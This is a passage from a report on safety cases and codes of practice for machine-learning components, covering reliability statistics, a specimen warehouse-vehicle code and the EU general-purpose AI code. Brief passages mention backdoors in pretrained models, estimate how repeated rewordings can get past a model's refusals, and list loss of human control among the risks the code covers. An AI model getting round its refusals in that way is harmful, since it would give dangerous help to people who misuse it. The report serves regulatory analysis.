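Solving this gives N ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small. For p = 1 in 10,000, the airport needs 29,956 tests without a failure. If one test fails, it needs many more tests to support the same claim:

| Claimed limit on failures | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
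| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

The last column applies only if the developers leave the system as it is. If they correct the fault, they have a new version and must start again. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes starting again as the practice for nuclear protection systems. It also reports that the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, underwent 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands. Passing them all would give more than 99% confidence in that claim.

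The 95% figure describes the test, not the chance that the system is good enough. To calculate that chance, an assessor would also need to estimate what it was before the tests began.

For a system that works continuously, the equivalent measure is failures per hour. If the failure rate is constant, showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000 hours requires about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years for one unit. An operator with 100 identical units could accumulate those hours in about four months, but a test run only from May to August would not show how the units perform in snow.

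These figures explain why testing soon reaches a limit. Penny and colleagues put that limit at about 100,000 hours between failures. The Civil Aviation Authority later used a stricter limit of 10,000 hours for equipment that a provider tests without knowing how it works inside. Beyond that, the Authority expects the provider to obtain design information from the supplier. For an ML component, this information can show that the developers used a careful process, but it cannot confirm the learned behaviour line by line.

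### Tests that are not independent

The calculation assumes that each test gives new information. This assumption can easily fail with video. Suppose the airport films 100 vehicles and takes 300 frames of each, 30,000 in total. If the detector either recognises a vehicle in every frame or misses it in every frame, the airport has in effect done only 100 tests. A perfect result would then show with 95% confidence only that the system misses fewer than about 3% of vehicles, which is roughly 300 times weaker than a claim of 1 in 10,000.

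The same reasoning weakens the argument that a car will detect a stop sign because it has many chances to do so as it approaches. If the detector failed in 5% of frames at random, it would almost never miss the same sign 20 times in a row. But if 1 sign in 20 has a sticker that causes the detector to fail, the detector could miss that sign in every frame and still succeed in 95% of frames overall.

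Some statistical methods do not require tests to be fully independent. A theorem in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a cautious level of confidence that an assessor can use when tests may be related. The assessor can then check whether a conclusion still holds when independence is in doubt, but the theorem cannot make up for the lack of variety in a set of near-identical images.

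### When conditions change

The tests must also match the conditions of use. For random testing, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states that each type of case must be as likely to occur in the tests as in real operation. Test and operating conditions often differ, and Bishop and Povyakalo calculate how much this can matter.

In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five types of demand. If real demands occur in the same proportions, the result supports a claim of about 1 failure in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The rarest type accounts for only six of the tests, or 0.2%, but it might turn out to make up 10.2% of real demands. Six successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39% on that type, and 10.2% of 39% is 4%. The tests would then support a claim of only about 1 failure in 25, which is 40 times worse, even though the system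 is the same.

A firm can protect itself by adding tests where it is uncertain. With 300 extra tests of the rare type, the claim in this example would weaken only to about 1 in 450. With 300 extra tests of every type, or 1,500 in total, the original claim would still hold after a change of this size.

This is harder with images, because developers must first decide what the types are. AMLAS's stop-sign example lists four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, and three each of general light, obstruction and damage, but leaves out snow. That makes 1,728 combinations, although some, such as strong glare in thick fog, may not occur. Testing all 1,728 of them 299 times each would take more than 500,000 tests.

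AMLAS also recommends that verification data contain more difficult cases than normal use would. Such data help developers find faults, but the failure rate measured on them is not the rate to expect on the road. A developer making a numerical claim must either run a second, representative set of tests or correct the figures for the difference.

Some demands will fall outside the operating conditions. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) treats these separately from failures inside the operating conditions. Suppose the runway system misses at most 1 vehicle in 10,000 in the conditions the airport tested, but 1 vehicle in 1,000 appears in snow, which it did not test. If the system might miss every vehicle in snow, the airport can claim only that it misses no more than about 1 vehicle in 900 overall. The airport would gain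 more by making it a rule to switch the system off in snow and detect vehicles another way than by running another 100,000 tests in clear weather.

Failure rates can also change as lenses get dirty, vehicles change or the supplier retrains the model. *CUBICS* (2026) names rare events and changing failure rates among the problems that numerical methods for safety assurance must handle. Methods that update the estimated failure rate as operating data arrive can help, provided that someone finds out about the failures. A runway system that misses a vehicle does not record the miss unless another sensor or a person notices it.

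### Criticisms of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Engineers asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may stop when they have enough. She would rather they look for ways the system could be unsafe.

Defenders reply that a good safety case includes that search. SW01's guidance requires a provider to identify any evidence that contradicts its claim and resolve the contradiction before treating the requirement as satisfied. AMLAS requires verification by people who did not develop the model and who deliberately look for difficult cases. These rules reduce the bias but do not remove it, because the firm that wants approval usually still chooses the tests and pays for them.

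The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led an independent review, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard. He found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had a long service record, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

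Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces keep safety cases but make them shorter and concentrate on the main risks. He wanted the people who operate the equipment to help write them and to be able to understand them. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that writers would not start from the conclusion that the equipment is safe. The Nimrod's long record was a form of field evidence, and SW01's guidance accepts such evidence only with backing that past use resembled the proposed use and that the failure records are complete. A company that cites a million uneventful hours with its detector should have to show both.

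Safety cases also need skilled people to write and assess them. Penny and colleagues noted in 2001 that safety expertise was scarce. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) describes the work as mostly manual, expensive and prone to error, and cites a preliminary safety case for airport surveillance that ran to 200 pages. An assessor of an ML component needs to understand statistics, machine learning and the hazards of the site, and few people know all three.

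The usual answer is to share the work through templates, software tools and published examples. AMLAS supplies templates, but Sivakumar and colleagues found that researchers who propose methods for machine learning often do not publish a complete safety case, which leaves newcomers with little to learn from. Some complete examples exist, including the one for the wildfire alert system. A team can also fill in every box of a template without thinking hard about whether the argument fits its system. Templates save an assessor time on the structure of the argument, but not on judging whether the evidence is good enough.

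### Automated vehicles and ships

Lawmakers have nevertheless chosen goals supported by safety arguments for several new kinds of automated transport. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which it will use to judge whether self-driving vehicles are safe enough. The principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government called for evidence on the principles in 2025, and at the end of that year it aimed to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

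A manufacturer could not show that a self-driving vehicle meets this standard through road testing alone. Britain has about five road deaths for every billion miles that vehicles travel. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicle has a lower rate, a manufacturer would need about 600 million miles without a death. Showing that the vehicle is as safe as a careful, competent driver would presumably take even more, because such drivers are presumably safer than average. The manufacturer would have to combine road tests with simulation, analysis of the design and monitoring after launch, and a safety case is a way to explain how these fit together.

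The United Nations body that sets international vehicle rules has drafted a regulation on automated driving systems along these lines. The draft requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system and to produce a safety case, which authorities check by audit and their own tests. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles in service and report safety problems. A vote on the draft was scheduled for June 2026. Countries that apply such a regulation generally recognise one another's approvals, so one authority's judgement of a safety case could affect roads in many countries.

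The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has taken a similar approach in its code for autonomous ships. The code sets goals, the functions that a ship must perform to meet them, and the performance expected of each function. The shipowner has to describe how and where the ship will operate and to assess the risks, and the country where the ship is registered decides whether to approve it. The agency planned to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026 and to follow it with a mandatory code that would take effect on 1 January 2032. It intends to learn from ships operating under the voluntary code in the years between.

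## What an approved code for machine learning could contain

Firms that write safety cases for similar ML components face many of the same questions, such as how to separate their data, how many tests to run and what to do when a supplier retrains the model. An approved code could answer some of these for everyone. Its answers would carry legal weight, because a British firm that departed from the code might have to prove in court that it had met the law in another way. A clause that was wrong from the start, or became wrong later, could therefore push firms towards worse precautions.

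### Four tests for a clause

Four tests help to decide whether a measure belongs in a code:

- **Hazard.** Following the clause makes a particular kind of injury less likely.
- **Checking.** An inspector can find out from records or a site visit whether a firm has followed it.
- **Agreement.** Most competent engineers accept that the measure works.
- **Durability.** The clause is likely to stay right until the next revision, which could easily be five years away.

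A code can usually prescribe a measure that passes all four. If engineers agree on a method but the right result differs from site to site, the code can prescribe the process by requiring the firm to do the analysis, record it and act on it. If engineers do not agree on a method, the code should leave the goal in the legislation and let each firm argue that it has met that goal.

Adelard gives two reasons to avoid detailed clauses on how developers build a model. Development methods change so fast that a description of good practice may soon be out of date. And standards for conventional software rely on engineers finding and removing faults at each stage, which they usually cannot do with learned behaviour. A code would therefore probably achieve more by regulating the tests a model must pass and the safeguards around it than by regulating its training.

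The existing text closest to an approved code for machine learning is ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists about 30 of the specification's requirements and applies them to the same stop-sign detector that illustrates AMLAS. None of them sets a numerical standard of performance. They require firms to define, justify, analyse and trace things, and every performance figure in the example comes from its own analysis.

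Twelve measures could plausibly go into a code. The ratings in this table are judgements, and "partly" often means that engineers accept the principle but not any particular figure.

| Candidate | Hazard | Checking | Agreement | Durability | What the code should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Prescribe the process |
| Requirements derived from hazards | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Prescribe the process |
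| Data quality and coverage | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Prescribe the process |
| Separate test data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prescribe the measure |
| Performance threshold and sample size | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Prescribe the measure for one type of machine |
| Robustness | Partly | Yes | No | No | Leave a goal |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Yes | No | No | No | Leave a goal |
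| Independent monitor and fallback | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prescribe the measure |
| Human supervision | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Prescribe the process |
| Retesting after changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prescribe the measure |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prescribe the measure |
| Records | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prescribe a short list |

### Operating conditions and requirements

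For a driverless warehouse vehicle, a statement of operating conditions would cover the lighting, the floor, the vehicle's speed and the people it may meet. Adelard argues that it should also cover how often each condition occurs, because a model usually performs best in the conditions most common in its training data. A detector trained mainly on people standing in bright aisles may be less reliable in a dim loading bay, even if the supplier lists both settings as suitable.

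A duty to state the conditions should last, but a fixed list would not suit every site. The conditions must also be worded so that someone can check them. Adelard points out that software may be unable to tell whether an image meets a broad condition on lighting, whereas a light meter can easily show whether an aisle has at least 100 lux. The code should therefore require firms to choose their own measurable limits and make the vehicle stop outside them. A firm could also change the site to suit the detector, for example by adding lamps and a sensor that confirms they are working.

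Engineers derive the detector's requirements by working backwards from the injury. Suppose the vehicle travels at 2 metres a second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Its stopping distance is

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) = 1 + 2 = 3 metres.

The detector must therefore find a person at least 3 metres away, plus a margin for error. Hawkins describes the same reasoning for frequency. Dividing the number of stop signs a car could acceptably miss in 1,000 miles by the number it is expected to meet in that distance gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign.

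An inspector can check that each requirement traces back to a hazard, but needs engineering skill to judge the requirement's figures. The figures depend on the vehicle, so the code should prescribe the analysis rather than its result. The code should include a clause on this step because firms can overlook it, as the two medical companies in the AMLAS comparison did.

### Data for training and testing

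Adelard proposes that firms justify their data as relevant to the intended use, trustworthy, and sufficient to cover the operating conditions. Few engineers would object to these principles, but there is no agreed way to quantify them. Data that match normal operation contain few rare events, and adding examples of dangerous situations makes the dataset less realistic.

The stop-sign example shows how a firm could comply with a precise data clause without making anything safer. One requirement in the example is an equal number of images for each type of road sign. The collection of about 52,000 images from German roads has too few images of signs warning about particular wild animals, so the developers merge those signs into a single class. This makes the class sizes more equal without adding any images of the rare signs.

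The collection also has too few images of heavy rain, so the developers use generative AI to add rain to existing images and check a random sample of the results. Adelard accepts that simulated data can fill gaps, but thinks it would be hard to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data. A code should require the firm to list the kinds of people and conditions its detector will encounter, show what data it has for each, and explain how it dealt with the gaps.

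Many firms could not comply with a demand for complete records of training data, because most commercial developers start from a model that another company trained and may not know what data it used. Adelard notes that such a model could contain a backdoor, an accidental or malicious flaw that makes it misbehave in specific circumstances. Adelard still considers these models acceptable for many uses, especially where the hazard is low. The difficulty of getting training records is another reason for a code to concentrate on test data, which the firm can control.

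Separating test data from training data passes all four tests. It takes little effort, is long established and is a good way to expose overfitting. The clause should cover how the firm separates the data, because a random split of one collection may hide a fault. Adelard describes a model meant to find abnormalities in X-ray images that instead learns to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the abnormal ones. If the developers split those images at random, the name appears in both sets and the model still scores well.

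For a person-detector, the equivalent mistake would be to train on some images of a worker and test on others from the same shift. The code should require that nobody in the test data also appears in the training data. It should also bar developers from accessing the test data until the final test, as the US medical device regulator recommends.

### Performance thresholds and robustness

A performance threshold needs a measure, a number and a sample size. Adelard warns that suppliers report various measures that support different claims. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of the people present that it detects. A detector that reported only the ten most obvious people in a warehouse could have perfect precision while missing everyone else. For this hazard, a code should use recall and count each encounter with a person once, however many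 images the camera takes.

The statistics of sample size are not in dispute, and an inspector can easily check a result against a threshold. Choosing the threshold is harder because it means deciding how much risk is acceptable. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 might be tolerable for a slow vehicle with a separate emergency stop, but far too high for a fast vehicle without one. The threshold may also become outdated. If good detectors came to miss only 1 person in 100,000, firms could still cite the old figure until HSE revised it.

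These problems are manageable in a code that covers one type of machine in stated conditions. Firms would know how much testing is enough, and a firm with better evidence could still use a different figure. A single threshold for every use of machine learning could not be justified in this way.

Testing takes more work for some tasks than for others. In most applications, a person has to label each test image or review each output, which Adelard considers impractical on a large scale. Staged encounters in a warehouse avoid much of this work, because the tester already knows that a person is there.

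Robustness means that a model still works when its input changes slightly, for example through blur, glare or dust on the lens. In the stop-sign example, engineers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to images until the model's score falls below the required level. The chosen model meets the requirement up to a haze level of 0.5. The stated aim is for the detector to cope with fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but Hawkins does not give the visibility in metres that 0.5 represents or any results for human drivers. The test is therefore easy to repeat, but it is uncertain how its results relate to the hazard.

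Engineers also disagree about which changes to simulate, and the tools are developing quickly, so a code should leave robustness as a goal. The threshold test can cover part of robustness if some encounters take place at the limits of the operating conditions, such as the dimmest permitted light.

### Unfamiliar images and independent safeguards

A detector may receive an input unlike anything in its training data, such as an image of a worker in a costume or one from a camera half covered by tape. Researchers call these inputs "out of distribution" and are developing ways to recognise them from a model's outputs or internal values. A vehicle could then slow down whenever its detector received such an input.

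Adelard advises against relying heavily on such warning systems at present. They learn what is normal from the training data, so they may share the detector's blind spots, and some make the detector itself less accurate. A model's own confidence score is no substitute, because there is little evidence that a model with a score of 99% is right 99% of the time. An inspector could confirm that a vehicle had a warning system, but not that it would work. The code should not prescribe a method, and it should not accept a warning system as the only safeguard.

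Simpler checks are more dependable. Hawkins suggests that software could reject an image before the model processes it if the image is too dark or noisy, or if the camera has dead pixels. Rejecting an image could then trigger a safe state in the vehicle. These checks would not catch every unfamiliar scene, but engineers can specify and test them in the ordinary way.

Adelard expects confidence in the AI component to remain limited, so it looks for safety in the wider system. A firm can argue that the system tolerates any failure of the component, that other parts prevent a failure from causing harm, or that the component removes greater risks than it creates. The second argument usually needs monitors, of which Adelard describes three kinds:

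| Monitor | What it checks | Example on a warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions and inputs are within limits | A light sensor that stops the vehicle in a dark aisle |
| Health | Whether the model's internal state suggests a problem | A warning when the model's confidence is low |
| Behaviour | Whether the system's outputs stay within safe limits | A controller that caps speed near a packing area |

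Health monitors are the weakest because they usually depend on the model they are checking, whereas environment and behaviour monitors can use conventional technology. Each monitor also needs a fallback for the system to use when the monitor finds a problem. Ordinary software can rarely take over the AI's task, but a warehouse vehicle can normally stop instead.

A laser scanner that stops the vehicle when anything comes too close passes all four tests. It directly prevents a collision, an inspector can check it with a dummy, and it does not become obsolete when the model changes. However, tight limits remove some of the benefit of AI, since a scanner cannot tell a person from a pallet and may stop the vehicle for either. The learned detector is still useful because it can slow the vehicle earlier and steer it around people.

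The clause must define "independent", because a second model trained on the same images could fail to recognise the same people as the first. Adelard says developers can vary the order or selection of training data but cannot predict how different the resulting models will be. Requiring a different type of sensor with no learned component would be clearer.

### Human supervision

Adelard distinguishes three forms of human oversight. A person may start each specified task ("in command"), approve the important decisions ("in the loop"), or watch the system and step in when necessary ("on the loop"). Adelard considers having a person in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses. A warehouse with driverless vehicles would probably have a person on the loop instead, because having to approve every movement would defeat the vehicles' purpose.

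That person has to notice the danger and act in time. If a worker steps out 3 metres ahead of a vehicle moving at 2 metres a second, the vehicle will reach the worker in 1.5 seconds unless it brakes. On the figures used earlier, it needs the full 3 metres to stop, so even an instant response would barely prevent a collision, and a supervisor watching ten vehicles on a screen would have almost no chance of responding in time.

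People who supervise a system may also stop checking it after it has worked well for months, or ignore it if it often raises false alarms. Adelard warns that firms sometimes put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors that nobody could have caught.

A code should require timed trials of supervision, but only if the firm relies on supervision in its safety case. An inspector can see that a supervisor is present, but that is little evidence that the supervision works. The trials would use realistic workloads and include failures that the supervisor did not expect. If supervisors did not respond in time, the firm could not count them as a safeguard.

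### Retraining and other changes

Adelard says that any change to the data, the model or the training process is likely to require complete revalidation, because even a different order of training data can significantly alter the result. Complete revalidation is therefore the safest default for a code, but it could discourage suppliers from fixing faults.

American medical device law offers one response. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to get its authorisation before they make significant changes to many devices. A manufacturer can avoid repeated applications by including a predetermined change control plan in an earlier application. In 2022, Congress explicitly authorised the FDA to accept such plans, as Al-Faruque reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (2026).

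FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, which the FDA's 2025 version of the guidance keeps:

1. A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, including the results that each change must achieve.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, both separately and together.

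If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that examines images of skin lesions. The plan allows the manufacturer to add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, provided that the software performs as well on them as before. Two new phones meet both conditions, so the manufacturer can add them straight away. Adding a thermal camera is outside the plan and needs a new application.

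The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous one. Suppose a plan allowed each update to lower the detection rate by up to one percentage point from the previous version. Ten updates could then lower it by ten points without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the original prevents this gradual decline.

Medical regulators in other countries are considering similar plans. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), describes common principles under which planned changes must stay within the device's original purpose and the manufacturer must set numerical criteria for them in advance. The forum expects most changes to the plan itself to need new authorisation, since otherwise a manufacturer could rewrite the criteria that its product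 had failed.

Such a plan would not give a British warehouse vehicle an exemption, because its owner doesn't need HSE's permission to update it. The useful part is committing to a test before anyone knows the result. A code could require full retesting by default but let a supplier show that a smaller planned test is enough for a particular change.

Experts disagree more about models that learn continuously. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, including updates to devices that adapt as they work, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go. Adelard would restrict continuous learning to uses where the system could tolerate any future behaviour of the model. A first code should exclude these systems and leave their owners to make their own safety case.

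### Incidents and records

Testing before use cannot find every fault. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will track harmful events for each version, how they will respond to risks they did not foresee, and whether they can restore an earlier version. A workplace code could turn these questions into duties to record failures, investigate them and withdraw a faulty version.

An independent scanner can help find these failures, because every stop for a person the detector did not report is a recorded miss. Owners would then learn about failures without waiting for an injury, and could pass the records to the supplier, which can compare them across sites. The 1974 Act also places duties on those who design and supply equipment for work, so a code could address suppliers as well as owners.

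Records belong in a code because an inspector cannot check the other clauses without them. Adelard recommends version control for all the data, the training method and the final model, but a code could require only records of the model version, the test data and the test results, including failures.

### Detail in the code or in a guide

The British government had to decide how much detail to include when it wrote its voluntary code on AI cyber security. It consulted on a draft with 12 principles in 2024, according to its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Of the 107 people and organisations that answered a question about detail, 45% thought the draft had enough, 32% thought it did not and 23% did not know. The government described the 45% as a majority, although it was less than half. The most common comment, both from those who thought the draft had enough detail and from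 those who did not, was a request for more.

The government kept the principles short to avoid making the code prescriptive, and published a separate implementation guide. It also added a thirteenth principle on what happens when an organisation transfers or retires a model or its training data. Such transfers and retirements matter for safety records too, since a warehouse may still be using a detector after its supplier has closed.

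The government planned to take the code and guide to ETSI, one of the three European standards bodies, as the basis for a global standard. It chose ETSI because industry has an important role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast. A voluntary code could therefore become a technical standard without first becoming law.

Whether a requirement went in an approved safety code or in a guide would have legal consequences. HSE could update a guide every year without a minister's consent, but a firm that ignored the guide would not have to prove anything in court. It is probably best to put a few stable duties in the code and to put methods, such as how to choose postures and clothing for a test, in the guide.

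The cyber security code also assigns actions to particular groups, such as developers and system operators. The government changed the name of one group from "data controller" to "data custodian" after respondents pointed out that "data controller" already had a meaning in data protection law. A safety code for machine learning would need to name these groups as carefully, because its duties would fall on several organisations.

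### A specimen code for a warehouse vehicle

The following clauses are an illustration, not a draft from HSE or any other body. A real code would also have to fit existing standards for driverless industrial trucks and deal with hazards such as falling loads and cyber attacks.

> These illustrative clauses apply to driverless warehouse vehicles that travel at up to 2 metres a second and use an ML component (the "detector") to find people, unless the model continues to learn in use. **(1)** The owner must state the conditions in which the vehicle may run, in measurable terms where possible, including the light level, the vehicle's speed and load, and the postures and clothing of people it may meet. The vehicle must stop if conditions fall outside these limits. **(2)** The supplier must not use the test encounters, or any other images of the people in them, to train or choose the model. **(3)**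 Before the vehicle enters service, the tester must show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people in the operating conditions. A total of 2,995 independent, representative encounters without a miss is enough, where an encounter is one approach to one person. The detector misses a person if it does not report them in time for the vehicle to stop short of them. **(4)** A separate device must stop the vehicle before it hits a person, whether or not the detector has reported them. The device must use a different type of sensor and contain no ML component. **(5)** After any change to the model, the camera or the computer that runs the model, the tester must repeat the test in clause 3. If the new version fails, the owner must restore the last version and equipment that passed, or withdraw the vehicle. **(6)** The owner must record, investigate and report to the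 supplier every case in which the separate device stops the vehicle for a person whom the detector missed. The supplier must warn other owners of the same version, and keep each version of the model, its test data and all its test results, including failures.

At one encounter a minute, the test in clause 3 would take about 50 hours. Repeated approaches by the same person in the same clothes would not be independent, just as successive video frames of one vehicle are not, so the guide would need to specify how many people to use and how often they should change their clothing, posture and position.

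Clause 3 would be inadequate without clause 4. At that miss rate, a vehicle that met 200 people a day would miss someone about every five days, like the port truck in the earlier example. If the independent device also failed in 1 of every 1,000 such cases, and the two failures were unrelated, they would coincide about once in 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. In a fleet of 100 vehicles, that would happen about once every 50 days. An owner with a large fleet might therefore need stricter figures than the code's, or lower speeds that make a collision harmless.

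### A new camera

Suppose an owner replaces a broken camera with an identical one. Clause 5 applies to "any change to the camera", so on a strict reading the vehicle needs another 50 hours of tests. That would be excessive for a spare part. The clause should exempt identical parts, subject to a short check that the technician has fitted and aimed the camera correctly.

A different model of camera is a more serious change. In the stop-sign example, the training images come from a different camera than the car's. The developers accept them because the two cameras perform comparably and the images have the same resolution. That may be reasonable for training data, but it does not show that the detector works with a new camera. Clause 5 rightly requires a new test, and recordings from the old camera cannot replace it.

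The supplier could reduce retesting by planning ahead, as the FDA's plans encourage. It could mount three suitable cameras on the vehicle during the original trials and use all three to record every encounter. If the detector passed with each camera, the owner could later switch between them without another 50 hours of tests.

Clause 1 is inadequate for thermal cameras. It lists the light level, which hardly matters to a camera that detects heat, but omits temperature. On a hot day, a person may be about as warm as the wall behind them and therefore hard to detect. The clause should also require the owner to state any other condition that could affect the sensor, because the drafters wrote the list with particular cameras in mind.

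### A retrained model

When a supplier retrains its model, can it reuse its test recordings? If the camera stays the same, the supplier can run the new model on the original 2,995 encounters within hours. Owners would get improvements quickly, but the recordings lose value as evidence each time the supplier learns from the results. A developer who sees that the detector missed a person behind a trolley may add similar images to the training data. Clause 2 forbids using the test recordings to train or choose a model, but an inspector would find it hard to prove that the results had not influenced the developer.

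Testing every version on new encounters would solve that problem, but a supplier could still pass by luck after repeated attempts. A model that misses exactly 1 person in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing the test. If a supplier made 20 such models and tested each on new encounters, there is about a 64% chance that at least one would pass. The supplier could release that model and truthfully report 2,995 encounters without a miss.

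Clause 6 helps by requiring the supplier to keep its failed results, but clause 5 has no rule for handling them. A better clause would require the supplier to declare in advance how many attempts it might make and to use a stricter test for each. With two attempts, each would need 3,688 encounters without a miss to keep the overall chance of passing by luck below 5%.

A full retest may also delay an urgent correction. Suppose the supplier finds that its detector misses people in a new type of jacket and has a retrained model ready. Until the new version passes, the owner must either run the vehicle with a known fault or stop using it. The code could allow the old version to run at a much lower speed, or only in areas without people, while testing continues.

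### A design with no separate detector

Some vehicles might use a single model that turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands. Such a model may never produce an output that means "person here". Clause 3 requires the tester to count people the detector misses, so it would not work for this design, and neither would part of clause 6.

An owner in Britain could still use the vehicle, but would have to depart from the code and might have to defend that choice in court. That could deter owners from buying it even if it were safer than vehicles with separate detectors.

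The drafters could instead base clause 3 on what the vehicle does. An encounter would count as a failure if the vehicle did not slow down or steer away by itself, so that the independent device had to stop it. The tester could apply this rule to either design, and clause 6 could refer to the same event instead of a "missed" person.

The wider clause makes updates harder to test. A supplier can test each new version of a separate detector by replaying recorded images. But when a model controls the whole vehicle, each turn changes what its camera sees next, so recordings from another version's journeys cannot show how the new version would behave. Each update would therefore need either another 50 hours of driving or a simulation that the firm could justify.

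The model could also create new dangers. It might avoid a person by steering into a storage rack, which would count as a success under clause 3. Adelard suggests that nuclear regulators and firms develop their methods on systems with limited control, such as those that adjust a single device, before they attempt fully autonomous ones. A code could likewise start with vehicles that follow fixed routes and can only slow down or stop.

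Clause 4 would need no changes for the new camera, the retrained model or the single-model design, because it does not depend on how the vehicle recognises people.

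## Codes of practice for general-purpose AI models

The specimen warehouse code covers a machine that does one job and has one obvious way of injuring people. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, answer medical questions or carry out long tasks on a computer. Other companies also build these models into their own products. The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. California and New York have instead passed laws that make developers publish and follow their own safety plans.

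### Why general-purpose models are a harder case

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot state its operating conditions in advance, as a warehouse owner can for a vehicle, because customers find many of the model's uses after release.

Statistical testing is also less useful for general-purpose models. A tester can stage 2,995 representative encounters between a vehicle and a person, but nobody knows what a representative sample of requests to a general-purpose model would be, and people who want to misuse the model choose their requests deliberately. If a model refuses 999 of every 1,000 requests for help with a weapon, someone who tries 1,000 different wordings has about a 63% chance of getting help at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

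A faulty pedestrian detector usually injures people one at a time, whereas a general-purpose model that helped someone make a biological weapon could contribute to thousands of deaths. Developers also change their training and testing methods within months, so most detailed clauses would be out of date before the end of the five years that a British code might have to last.

Few companies build the most advanced models, which makes regulation easier in one respect. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the safety part of the EU code with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. These experts assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A regulator can question that many companies individually, so a code saves it less work than it would in an industry with thousands of warehouses.

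### Who wrote the EU code and who signed it

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. These codes describe how providers can meet two sets of duties. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a policy on copyright. Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks of large-scale harm that come with the most advanced capabilities. Their providers must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

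The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years, which would extend the strictest duties well beyond the companies they had in mind.

The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants contributed, according to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final text, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

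By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It was still absent from the list, as were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

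### What the safety and security chapter requires

A signatory must first write a framework that explains how it will manage systemic risks. Before it releases a model, it must identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, reduce them and assess them again. It must always consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
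- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For each model, the developer sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision to release the model. The developer must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

The chapter combines all three types of regulation:

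| Provision | What the developer must do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 4.1, risk tiers | Set its own measurable levels of risk and justify them | Management-based |
| Measure 4.2, decision to proceed | Develop, release or use the model only if its risks are acceptable | Goal-based, but the developer defines "acceptable" |
| Appendix 3, evaluations | Choose and run rigorous tests for each risk | Management-based |
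| Measure 6.2, security | Use the listed measures, or others that achieve the same objectives | Prescriptive, with an option to do something equivalent |
| Measure 9.3, incident reports | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Prescriptive |

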